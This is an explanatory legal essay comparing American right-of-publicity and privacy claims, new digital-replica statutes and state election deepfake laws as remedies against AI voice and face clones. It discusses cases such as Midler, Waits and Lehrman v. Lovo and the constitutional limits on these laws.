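# Likeness and voice rights compared with election deepfake laws as controls on AI cloning

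## What are likeness rights and election deepfake laws, and what would make one better than the other?

Likeness rights and election deepfake laws are the two main American legal tools against AI clones, which are realistic AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Likeness rights belong to the person imitated. They consist of the right of publicity, some older privacy torts (civil wrongs for which the victim can sue) and recent statutes on "digital replicas", the legislators' term for AI clones. Election deepfake laws ban deceptive AI-generated or edited media about candidates or voting, or require a label on it. A prosecutor or an election board may enforce them. A singer whose cloned voice is used to sell soft drinks would turn to a likeness right. If a deepfake released a week before polling day showed a candidate confessing to taking a bribe, the candidate might use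 both.

Software can clone a voice from only a few recordings of the speaker, according to *States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025). The resulting audio makes that person seem to say something they never said.

### How the law came to protect identity

American law took up the question because of an earlier copying technology, the portable camera. In *The Right to Privacy*, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis (1890) complained that instant photographs and the press had invaded private life, and they wanted a remedy for people whose portraits circulated without permission. Libel and slander law did not provide one because it protected only reputation. The publication had to lower a person in the eyes of others, and the person's own distress was not grounds for a claim.

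Warren and Brandeis got around this by using case law on unpublished letters and works of art. English judges had stopped a publisher from issuing even a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. Courts had also protected letters with no literary or monetary value, so the two lawyers argued that property could not be the real basis of these rulings. They said the underlying principle was "that of an inviolate personality", which should cover a face or a spoken word as much as a diary.

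In 1902, New York's highest court refused to recognize a right to privacy. A flour company had put the face of Abigail Roberson, a teenager from Rochester, on 25,000 posters and magazine advertisements without asking her. She sued for $15,000 and an order to stop. She lost by four votes to three, as Kornstein (2006) recounts in *The Roberson Privacy Controversy*. Chief Judge Alton Parker cited the lack of precedent, the purely mental injury and the lawsuits that would follow. He also doubted that judges could separate public from private persons, and he feared for the freedom of the press. Proposals to control AI clones still raise those last two concerns.

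The public took Roberson's side, and at its next session, in 1903, New York's legislature responded with a statute that survives as sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. The statute made it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it let the victim sue for damages and an injunction. Roberson never received any money, as Gandhi (2026) notes in *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights*. When Parker protested about photographers during his 1904 presidential campaign, she reminded him in an open letter that his own court had denied any such right. She added that a girl who had never courted publicity had a better claim to that right than a candidate did.

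Georgia's Supreme Court went the other way in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). The company had printed a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an artist, next to one of a sickly, badly dressed man, with an invented testimonial in which Pavesich praised his policies, though he had none. The justices unanimously recognised a right of privacy and held that using a person's picture in an advertisement without consent violated it. They did not regard the advertisement as an exercise of free speech. The testimonial was also libellous, because it made Pavesich look like a liar to friends who knew he had no policy. According to *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort* (2012), no state high court had previously recognised a freestanding privacy tort. The opinion also limited the right in a way that matters for elections, since people who seek public office give up their privacy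 so far as the public needs to examine their fitness for it. That waiver concerns true facts about a candidate and applies much less clearly to invented ones.

The right of privacy suited people who wanted to be left alone, but most celebrities did not want that. In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), two chewing-gum makers fought over photographs of baseball players, with whom Haelan held exclusive contracts. Topps argued that a player had only a personal right not to have his feelings hurt, which he could waive but not sell, so Haelan's contracts gave it nothing to enforce against a rival. A majority of the Second Circuit disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that actors and ball-players would feel "sorely deprived" if nobody paid them for the use of their faces, and that such payments depend on the power to grant one advertiser an exclusive licence. He suggested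 calling that power the "right of publicity".

The case left American law with two reasons for protecting a likeness, dignity and money. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI and the Right of Publicity* (2023), some states still treat the right of publicity as an outgrowth of privacy, while others justify it on economic grounds. The law firm counted about 38 states with some form of the right in December 2023, 25 of them by statute.

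In 1960 William Prosser, dean of the law school at Berkeley, sorted the accumulated privacy cases into four torts: intrusion on a person's seclusion, public disclosure of private facts, false light, and appropriation (Richards and Solove, *Prosser's Mixed Legacy*, 2010). AI clones mainly concern the last two, since cloning usually involves inventing something rather than uncovering it.

### Four claims and what each protects

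The right of publicity is a person's right, under state law, to control certain uses, mostly commercial, of their name, voice or likeness. It protects the monetary value of a person's identity.

Appropriation is the privacy tort of taking someone's name or likeness for one's own use or benefit. SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity* reproduces this wording from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that American courts often rely on. The tort protects a person's control over their own identity, whether or not that identity has commercial value.

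False light is the privacy tort of publicly presenting someone in a false way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Under the Restatement, the defendant must have known the portrayal was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The tort protects people from the distress of being falsely portrayed in public, even when the portrayal does not harm their reputation. Some states do not recognise it.

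Defamation law, which covers libel and slander, protects people from false statements of fact, made to others, that damage their reputations. To win, public officials and public figures must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

One act can give rise to several of these claims, but their elements differ. Post and Rothman (2020) observe in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* that each tort's elements track the specific harm it exists to redress. Suppose someone clones a dentist's face for a toothpaste advertisement, and that she actually likes the toothpaste. Her reputation has not suffered, so she has no defamation claim, but the advertiser has used her likeness for its own benefit. If the clone confesses to drinking before surgery, defamation fits. If the clone tells an invented story about the death of her child, her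 neighbours may think no worse of her, so false light is the natural claim.

### What election deepfake laws do

California and Texas passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019, and most of the other states that have one acted in 2024 or later. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that 28 of them required labels, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label. The number of states with such laws was still 31 at the midterm elections in November. However, courts have permanently blocked the laws of California and Hawaii, which left 29 in effect by August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

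Election deepfake laws differ in reach. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, which lists Oregon among the states with bans, reports that most time-limited laws apply for 90 days before an election. Texas has a 30-day window, while Maryland's ban runs all year. Many laws cover only media realistic enough to convince a reasonable viewer, and many exempt satire, news organisations and online platforms. Some require proof that the distributor intended to deceive, while others require only that the distributor should have known the content was fake.

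Louisiana's law of June 2026 is a typical labelling rule with an unusually heavy penalty. A campaign advertisement that falsely depicts a candidate must carry a clear warning, and a violator who damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters can face a fine of up to $2,000 and two years in prison. An advertisement with the warning can keep running. Maryland's prosecutors must prove more. They have to show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, meant to influence a vote or something similar, and caused or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The statute does not define that harm.

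Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of state bills kept by a consumer-advocacy group that supports them, argues for election deepfake laws by warning that a fake video could appear hours before the polls open, when nobody has time to debunk it. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, accept the danger but object to the method. If legislators define AI narrowly, a liar can produce the same lie with another tool, and if they define it broadly, the law also covers ordinary photo editing. After its election deepfake law was struck down, Hawaii passed a law in July 2026 against using deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent, which looks much more like a likeness right.

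### The First Amendment terms

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits private lawsuits as well as prosecutions, because a judge who orders a speaker to pay damages is using the power of the state. Likeness rights are therefore not automatically exempt. Speech also doesn't lose protection just because it is false. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and most of the justices declined to treat false statements as a category of unprotected speech. A state therefore cannot defend an election deepfake law just by showing that the clone is fake.

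A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on deepfakes of candidates is content-based because whether it covers a video depends on what the video shows. A viewpoint-based law restricts only some views on a subject, as a ban would if it covered only deepfakes that make a candidate look bad. Courts almost never uphold viewpoint-based laws.

Content-based laws normally trigger strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it uses the least restrictive means. According to the NCSL's summary of the California litigation, the court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in election integrity but found the law insufficiently tailored to it.

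Courts apply a lighter test to limits on commercial speech, which is essentially speech that proposes a sale. The state may ban advertising that is misleading or that promotes something illegal. To restrict other advertising, it needs a substantial interest, a law that directly advances that interest, and a reasonable fit between the two. Rules that require advertisers to disclose plain facts face an even easier test. A right against the use of one's face to sell toothpaste is therefore fairly likely to survive a court challenge. A campaign advertisement, however much the campaign spends on it, is political speech and receives the strongest protection.

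Challengers can contest a law as a whole, in a facial challenge, or only its use in one case, in an as-applied challenge. If a facial challenge succeeds, nobody can enforce the law against anyone, while a successful as-applied challenge leaves the rest of the law standing. Facial challenges are usually very hard to win, but in speech cases the overbreadth doctrine lets a court strike down a whole law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. The doctrine exists because people may keep quiet rather than risk prosecution, and then no test case would arise. Election deepfake laws have faced facial challenges soon after passage. Defendants in publicity and privacy suits mostly raise free speech as a defence to the particular claim, so a plaintiff's defeat tends to narrow the right without abolishing it.

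Another federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, limits both kinds of law. It shields online services from most liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property law. Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025) reports that a federal judge relied on Section 230 in August 2025 to strike down a California law that would have barred platforms from hosting deceptive election content.

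### Four yardsticks

Whether a likeness right or an election deepfake law is the better control on an AI clone depends on four things.

One is whether the law survives constitutional challenge. A statute that a court has blocked helps nobody, however well its drafters understood the problem.

Another criterion is coverage, both of people and of uses. Louisiana's labelling law leaves out candidates for federal office, so it doesn't require a warning on a fabricated video of a congressional candidate. New York's 1903 statute covers only advertising and trade. Neither law clearly protects a schoolteacher whose colleague circulates a racist rant in a clone of the teacher's voice, because the teacher isn't a candidate and the recording isn't obviously an advertisement.

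Relief has to be quick and effective. Damages paid two years after an election do not change the result, and Maryland's power to seek the removal of false voting information does not guarantee that a correction will reach voters before they vote. But for a performer who has lost a fee, late payment may still be a good remedy.

The last criterion is how much legitimate speech the law restricts, such as parody, news reports, documentaries and a campaign's openly labelled satire of its opponent. This criterion conflicts with coverage. A law broad enough to protect every person from every unwanted imitation would also give politicians a way to suppress mockery, and it would be the easiest kind of law to challenge in court.

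## What must a person prove when an AI copies their voice or face?

Most states allowed people to sue over a copied identity long before any legislature wrote a statute on digital replicas, and the main voice-cloning lawsuits still rely on that older law. A plaintiff generally has to show that the copy identifies them, that the defendant used it in a way the law covers, that they did not consent, that the defendant gained an advantage, and that they suffered harm.

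The list depends on the state. California's judge-made right of publicity includes all five, and the advantage need not be commercial. New York has no judge-made right. It relies on sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, which followed the Roberson case and now cover voices as well as pictures. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), a case about two cloned voices, the federal judge J. Paul Oetken listed four elements. The defendant must have used the plaintiff's name, portrait, picture or voice, within New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent.

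### The five elements

To prove identity, a plaintiff must show that people recognise them, which is possible even if their face isn't visible. In Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. (1974), a cigarette company's television commercial showed a racing driver's car. The company had changed the car's number, and viewers could not make out the driver's features, but some still recognised the car as his from its markings and red paint. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company had invaded the driver's interest in his own identity.

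New York's highest court similarly accepted in Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive Software (2018) that a computer-generated character can be a "portrait" under the statute. The actress Lindsay Lohan still lost because the video-game character she complained about did not recognisably depict her. A realistic face clone should pass this test easily.

The person must also prove that the defendant used their identity in a way the law covers. Plaintiffs usually bring evidence of advertising, marketing or sales, according to *Rethinking the Right of Publicity in Deepfake Age*, a law-review post from MTLR. Preminger and Kugler (2024) write in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* that these commercial uses nearly always lead to liability, but that the defendant may have a free-speech defence for films and other expressive works.

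Consent is often a question of how much the plaintiff agreed to. Performers have long signed broad licences, and Preminger and Kugler point out that this did little harm while studios could do only so much with their footage. With AI, the same licence might seem to permit a whole new performance. During the 2023 actors' strike, studios reportedly proposed scanning extras for one day's wage and using their faces indefinitely. Preminger and Kugler want courts to require explicit permission for a deepfake, separate from the ordinary licence.

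The defendant's advantage is usually money, but in California it could also be something like winning a union election by circulating a rival's cloned voice. New York's statute would probably not apply in that case, because the voice was not used for advertising or trade.

The harm may be a lost fee, a damaged reputation or distress. Two cases about singers show how courts set damages for each, and they also extended the right of publicity to voices.

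### Midler, Waits and the sound-alike

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, planned nineteen television commercials built around pop songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers and used imitators when it couldn't get them. Bette Midler's manager refused when he heard the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. People who knew Midler's work thought they were hearing her. The agency had a licence for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture, so her lawsuit concerned only the imitation of her voice.

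The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Judge John Noonan agreed with the defendants that Section 3344 of California's Civil Code did not apply. It covers the use of a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness", but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own, and "likeness" meant a visual image. However, the statute's remedies expressly add to any rights a person already has, so Midler could still sue under California's common law, which had protected the racing driver's identity.

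Copyright law did not block Midler's claim, because it protects works fixed in a recording or on paper, and a voice itself is not fixed. Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar case in 1970, but she had claimed rights in the public's association of her with a particular song, and the advertiser had paid to use that song. Midler claimed rights only in her voice, and Noonan wrote that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity."

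The court held only that a seller commits a tort when it deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. Judge Noonan expressly declined to hold that every vocal imitation in advertising is a tort.

Midler sought $10 million from Ford, but the trial judge dismissed Ford from the case for lack of evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bette Midler Loses Ford Sound-Alike Lawsuit* (1989). A jury then awarded her $400,000 against the agency, but no punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the plaintiff's loss. The Supreme Court let the judgment stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

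Tom Waits recovered far more. He had a gravelly voice and had said publicly that he never did commercials. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke based a radio advertisement for SalsaRio Doritos on his song "Step Right Up". It hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The agency's producer saw the danger, so he asked Carter to tone the imitation down, recorded an alternative version with another singer, and warned his superior. An executive spoke to a lawyer for ten minutes but did not mention that the singer sounded like Waits. Frito-Lay, which makes Doritos, chose Carter's version after the agency promised to cover any damages, and more than 250 stations broadcast it.

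The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation: $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for hurt feelings and $75,000 for lost goodwill and future publicity value. It added $2 million in punitive damages. Judge Robert Boochever's opinion in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992) upheld these awards. It struck out only a further $100,000 awarded under federal trademark law, because that compensated Waits twice for the same injury. Boochever reasoned that the ad made Waits, who was known for refusing endorsements, look like a hypocrite. The punitive award stood largely because Tracy-Locke's staff knew about the Midler decision, then three months old, and went ahead.

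Waits's case also clarified what a plaintiff must prove. Style isn't protected, so singing blues in a gravelly voice does not by itself infringe Waits's rights. The trial judge told jurors that people familiar with Waits must have believed he was singing, not merely been reminded of him. His voice also had to be known to many people over a fairly large area, though he did not need to be a superstar. Most people who aren't famous can't meet that requirement.

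AI changes the argument about section 3344. In a sound-alike commercial, the voice belongs to the imitator. A clone involves no imitator, so a plaintiff can argue that the software uses the plaintiff's own "voice" within the meaning of the statute. The defendant can answer that the sounds are new and that no person spoke them. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, reports a similar defense in Japan. The anonymous operator of a TikTok account had used a clone of the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's voice to narrate more than 180 videos, and argued that the voice only sounded like his. The Tokyo District Court nevertheless treated the use as an infringement of his publicity rights.

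David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, is suing Google in a California court over an AI voice in its research and note-taking tool, NotebookLM. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported in October that the judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. Greene therefore still has to prove his allegations.

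### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. In October 2019 an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, paid Sage $400 to record what the buyer called test scripts for radio ads. When she asked what the recordings were for, the buyer replied that only people inside the company would hear them. In May 2020 another anonymous buyer offered Lehrman $1,200 for recordings for "research purposes only" and, at his request, guaranteed in writing not to use the scripts for anything else.

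Both buyers allegedly worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software by subscription, and Sage's buyer was allegedly one of its founders. In July 2023 the two actors listened to the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard a narrator who sounded like Lehrman. Lovo's software had produced the voice. Lovo was selling a clone of Lehrman as "Kyle Snow" and one of Sage as "Sally Coleman". It had also played Sage's real recording next to her clone in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo, it replied that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had withdrawn both voices, which the actors dispute.

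The plaintiffs sued Lovo in May 2024. In July 2025 Judge Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so Oetken did not find that Lovo had broken the law.

The trademark claims failed. Federal trademark law, the Lanham Act, protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes be such a sign, and that its owner does not have to be a celebrity. But Lehrman and Sage sell their voices as a service, so in a recording the voice is mainly the product. He compared the voice to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar. An appeals court had held that those photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. He also worried that if a voice were a trademark, Lehrman could sue a newcomer born with a similar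 one, because trademark infringement does not depend on intent.

The false advertising claim failed because Lovo openly sold the voices as clones. Lovo may have been wrong to tell customers that they were getting full commercial rights, but the Lanham Act covers false statements about a product's nature or qualities, not about its licensing.

Most of the copyright claims failed as well. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds themselves, and the Copyright Act expressly allows new recordings that imitate them. The clones spoke new words, so they legally counted as imitations, even if they sounded exactly like the actors. Sage kept one copyright claim, over Lovo's use of a clip of her real recording in its presentations. Oetken also dismissed the claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings, because the actors had not explained what training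 involves, but he let them try again.

The actors' fraud claim mostly repeated their contract claim. New York's Civil Rights Law is the state's only remedy for the misuse of a person's identity, so it displaced their other common-law claims, such as unjust enrichment.

The actors met every requirement of sections 50 and 51. Lovo mainly argued that the statute did not cover replicas of living people, because New York had passed a separate provision on digital replicas of dead performers. Oetken replied that New York's courts had already applied the old statute to computer-generated images of living people, so the legislature had no need to mention them. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture", and he noted that a clone made from a short sample can be used to say anything, indefinitely.

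Lovo had advertised its clones as practically indistinguishable from the originals, which helped the actors show that their voices were recognisable. Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo, because otherwise anyone could escape the statute by renaming a stolen voice. Tutorials and promotional articles counted as advertising or trade because they attracted customers. Lovo did not raise a free-speech defence.

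The hardest issue was the deadline for suing. Section 51 gives a plaintiff one year from first publication, not from discovery, and Lovo had publicised the voices well over a year before the suit. The year starts again if the defendant republishes the material, and Oetken thought this might apply because the software kept producing new clips in the same voices. But someone who discovers a single cloned advertisement fourteen months after it was published is probably too late.

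Two other claims survived. The Fiverr messages could form an enforceable contract, even though the buyers had used screen names. The actors could also sue under New York's consumer protection laws, because Lovo had promised its subscribers commercial rights that it apparently did not have. That promise left subscribers at risk of being sued under section 51 and had allegedly drawn customers away from the actors.

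The case never reached trial. The actors filed a second amended complaint that described the training more fully, and discovery, the exchange of evidence, was due to finish in January 2026, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo asked the court to dismiss the new training claim in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and the actors responded in their *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025). Lovo filed for liquidation before the June 2026 hearing, and Oetken halted the case in late May. The company listed $245,224 in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). If the actors ever win, that is little to collect from, especially since they sued on behalf of a class of performers.

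### Is training a use?

The Lovo decision leaves open whether merely training a model on someone's voice counts as using it under the right of publicity. Oetken considered training only under copyright and contract. His analysis of the Civil Rights Law concerned the clones that Lovo sold and advertised.

The case for treating training as a use starts with the voices' value to the company. Noonan asked why the agency would have approached Midler if her voice was worth nothing to it, and the same question applies to a company that collects thousands of hours of narration. The recordings also capture the narrators' real voices rather than an imitator's. If the resulting product competes with the narrators, they have lost something they could have charged for.

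One argument against a right to block AI training on a person's voice is that courts have found misuse of identity where an audience could recognize the person, and nobody can hear a voice in a model's parameters. If the model blends thousands of speakers and its output resembles none of them, it is hard to say whose identity was taken. Judge Oetken distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch. A right against training would also resemble a right to stop a young actor from learning by listening.

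Under existing law the objection looks stronger, because a person must prove identity as part of the claim, and value alone is not enough. Training on a voice would then matter mainly as evidence that a recognisable clone is a deliberate copy, not a coincidence. A narrator whose voice the system never reproduces would have to rely on a contract or on copyright. But the publisher often owns the copyright, and the defendant may plead fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Oetken cited a June 2025 ruling that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use, but did not decide whether the same applies to voices.

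Other judges are now considering the question. Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI systems, and both companies asked for dismissal in the summer of 2026 (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). In Massachusetts, the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have brought a proposed class action accusing Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*).

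### A narrator's voice for sale

Suppose Helen, an audiobook narrator in Albany, finds a stock voice called "Clara" on a text-to-speech website. The company copied forty of her audiobooks and cloned her voice from them. Unlike Lehrman and Sage, she has never dealt with the company, so she has no contract to enforce and depends on her likeness claim.

To prove identity, she would collect statements from listeners, producers and other narrators who think Clara is her, and play the two voices side by side. Calling the voice "Clara" does not protect the company. If the company had mixed her voice with those of two hundred other narrators and nobody recognised her in the result, her claim would probably fail for lack of this proof.

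Use for both advertising and trade is easy to prove, because the company plays Clara in website demonstrations and sells it to subscribers, some of them in New York.

The company will look for consent in Helen's contract with her publisher. A clause that lets the publisher sell the audiobooks does not let a stranger build a clone, but one that grants the publisher all rights in her voice, in any technology, would be a serious problem for her claim if the publisher had licensed the recordings to the company.

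New York requires proof that the use was for advertising or trade, so a plaintiff does not have to prove separately that the company gained an advantage. Helen does not have to show that Clara made a profit. Poor sales would reduce what Helen can recover, but the company still used her voice to attract customers.

Helen's harm includes the fee she would have charged and any bookings she has lost to Clara, her clone. If a subscriber has made Clara read something Helen would have refused, Helen can also ask for damages for distress, as Waits did. She should sue within a year of Clara's first appearance on the site rather than rely on the argument that each new clip restarts the limitation period.

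The narrator would have a harder time in California. The tort that Midler won on requires a widely known voice, and most audiobook listeners could not name their narrator. Her better argument would be that Clara is her own "voice" under section 3344, and that the company, unlike Young & Rubicam, did not hire another person to imitate her.

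## What do the new digital-replica statutes add?

California's section 3344 does not mention simulated voices, so a narrator who finds a clone of her voice on sale has to argue that a machine's output is still her "voice". Legislators can settle that kind of question by addressing replicas explicitly, and several states have done so. In August 2026 the legal blog Byte Back (2026) counted eight states with statutes on AI-generated replicas: Arkansas, California, Illinois, Montana, New York, Tennessee, Utah and Washington. Some of these laws mainly protect performers, celebrities or the dead, while others cover any identifiable person.

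The statutes also differ in what they treat as wrong. Tennessee prohibits using someone's voice or face without permission, while Washington also requires that the clone be deceptive. California, Illinois and New York have mostly regulated particular dealings, such as a producer's contract with an actor. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would add a national right.

### Tennessee: the copied voice

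Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect in July 2024. It amended a 1984 statute that gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, but not in their voice. The new law adds voice, defined as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. Bette Midler's claim under section 3344 failed because the voice in the commercial was Ula Hedwig's. That would make no difference in Tennessee, and neither would the fact that no human spoke a clone's words.

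The 1984 statute mostly covered advertising, merchandise and fundraising. The ELVIS Act also makes a person liable for publishing, performing or otherwise making available someone's voice or likeness while knowing that the use is unauthorised, even if the use doesn't sell anything. It extends liability to people who supply software or another tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

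The first of these rules would have made the case easier for Paul Lehrman, the voice actor who sued Lovo in New York, because he would not have needed to show that Lovo's tutorials counted as advertising. The rule on tools is less certain to have helped him. Lovo sold a general text-to-speech service with many voices, so a court would have to decide whether the "tool" was the whole service or only the voice called Kyle Snow.

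Tennessee's statute also gives a claim to the schoolteacher whose colleague circulates a racist rant in a clone of the teacher's voice, because the colleague has made the voice available to the public knowing that the teacher never agreed. The statute exempts news, criticism, satire and similar uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, but a fabricated recording passed off as real would not easily fit any of those exemptions.

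One section of the Act also protects music labels that have contracts with recording artists, as well as the artists themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). This protection owes more to Nashville's record business than to any theory of dignity. It lets a label act against a cloned song even if the singer would rather not sue.

### Washington: the clone that fools people

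Washington amended its Personality Rights Act, the state's right of publicity statute, with effect from 10 June 2026. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*, the amendment prohibits the unauthorised use of a "forged digital likeness", meaning a digitally created or altered image or audio representation that is indistinguishable from a genuine depiction, misrepresents the person's appearance, speech or conduct, and is likely to deceive a reasonable person.

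The teacher's case meets all three, and so does the video of a candidate confessing to a bribe. Washington has in effect given everyone, including politicians, a private claim against the kind of fabrication that election deepfake laws were written to stop. The claim is not limited to the weeks before a vote, and victims can bring it without waiting for a prosecutor or an election board to act.

Lehrman's case fits the new definition poorly. Lovo told its customers that they were buying clones and gave Lehrman's the made-up name Kyle Snow, so a listener who heard it explain some software would not necessarily believe anything false about Lehrman, though he has still lost work. In Washington he would probably do better relying on the older part of the statute, which already protected voices against commercial use.

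The amendment protects every person, living or dead, whether or not their identity has commercial value. It covers advertising, merchandise and fundraising, as well as nonprofit and non-commercial uses, which most publicity statutes do not cover. IP & Media Law Updates, a law firm's blog, calls Washington the only state whose deepfake right of publicity "squarely reaches non-commercial speech". That may understate Tennessee's law, whose wording does not limit the rule on making a voice available to commercial uses. The blog predicts a First Amendment challenge to Washington's statute and lists questions the text leaves open, including whether a clear disclaimer would cure a violation. A disclaimer should help with the third condition, since a viewer who reads "digitally reconstructed" is unlikely to be deceived, but it would help much less if it disappeared when someone reposted the clip.

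Victims can recover statutory damages, their actual losses, the defendant's profits and legal fees. They can also recover for emotional distress, humiliation and harm to reputation, which most publicity statutes do not cover. These emotional and reputational damages matter most to people with no endorsement fee to lose. Tom Waits's largest compensatory award was for hurt feelings, but he could claim only because he was widely known. In Washington, a teacher unknown outside their school can claim for distress.

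The law applies regardless of where the person lived or died, which may cause trouble. IP & Media Law Updates gives the example of a New York filmmaker who uses AI to recreate a dead Florida resident in a nationally distributed film. The filmmaker could face liability in Washington, although neither person has any real tie to the state. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld applying an earlier version of the statute to Jimi Hendrix's publicity rights, even though he was legally a New York resident when he died. But that dispute involved sales aimed at Washington, and the judges confined their ruling to those facts.

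### California, Illinois and New York: contracts and labels

The narrower statutes address a problem that the 2023 actors' strike made familiar, in which a performer signs a contract and later discovers that it permits a clone. California's AB 2602 and Illinois's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, both passed in 2024, use nearly the same test. A clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable if it lets the other side use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them.

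The clause fails only if all of these conditions are met. An extra who signs a vague clause without advice can escape it, but a vague clause stands if a lawyer negotiated it, and a precise clause stands even if the extra signed it alone. The statutes also apply only between the parties to the contract. Helen, the Albany narrator whose voice a stranger copied from her audiobooks, would have no claim under such a rule against the company that cloned it. The rule could only help her defeat a clause in her publisher's contract if the company relied on that clause as permission.

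Illinois also amended its Right of Publicity Act in 2024 to let people sue those who knowingly distribute unauthorised digital replicas. California's AB 1836 and New York's separate digital-replica right cover dead performers.

New York's labelling law, in force since June 2026, protects shoppers and gives no claim to people whose faces have been copied. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer", and the penalty for a first violation is $1,000. The statute defines such a performer as one who is *not* recognisable as any identifiable real performer, so a clone of a well-known actress falls under sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law instead. The label lets shoppers know that the performer is not a real person, and the requirement may slightly discourage advertisers from replacing actors.

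### The NO FAKES Act: a federal right

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would give every person in the country a right over digital replicas. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee reported, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new and highly realistic imitation, made by computer, of a voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify as a particular person's. The replica must be embodied in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission that the person did not perform or appear in, or in one where they did but the fundamental character of the performance has been materially altered.

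The definition covers only "computer-generated" replicas, so Midler and Waits would still have to sue their human imitators under state law. The replica must be "highly realistic", which leaves out cartoons and rough impressions. A synthetic voice blended from two hundred narrators is not covered because it is not "readily identifiable" as any of them. The definition also exempts sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised, so a label can clean up an old recording without asking the singer again.

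The NO FAKES Act's definition of a digital replica does not require deception. A clone openly presented as one is still a digital replica, and the bill expressly rules out the defence that the defendant labelled it as AI-made or unauthorised. In Louisiana, by contrast, a warning makes a false campaign advertisement lawful. A warning is irrelevant under the NO FAKES Act because the bill protects the person's control over the imitation, which a label does not restore.

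The right belongs to the individual, famous or not. It is a property right that the individual can license in whole or in part but cannot assign while alive, and creditors cannot take it through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order. Anyone who acquires the power to authorise replicas, by licence or inheritance, also becomes a "right holder". A record company with an exclusive contract can sue over a clone of its artist, and Tennessee has a similar arrangement. After death the right passes to heirs for ten years, and for longer if they keep using it.

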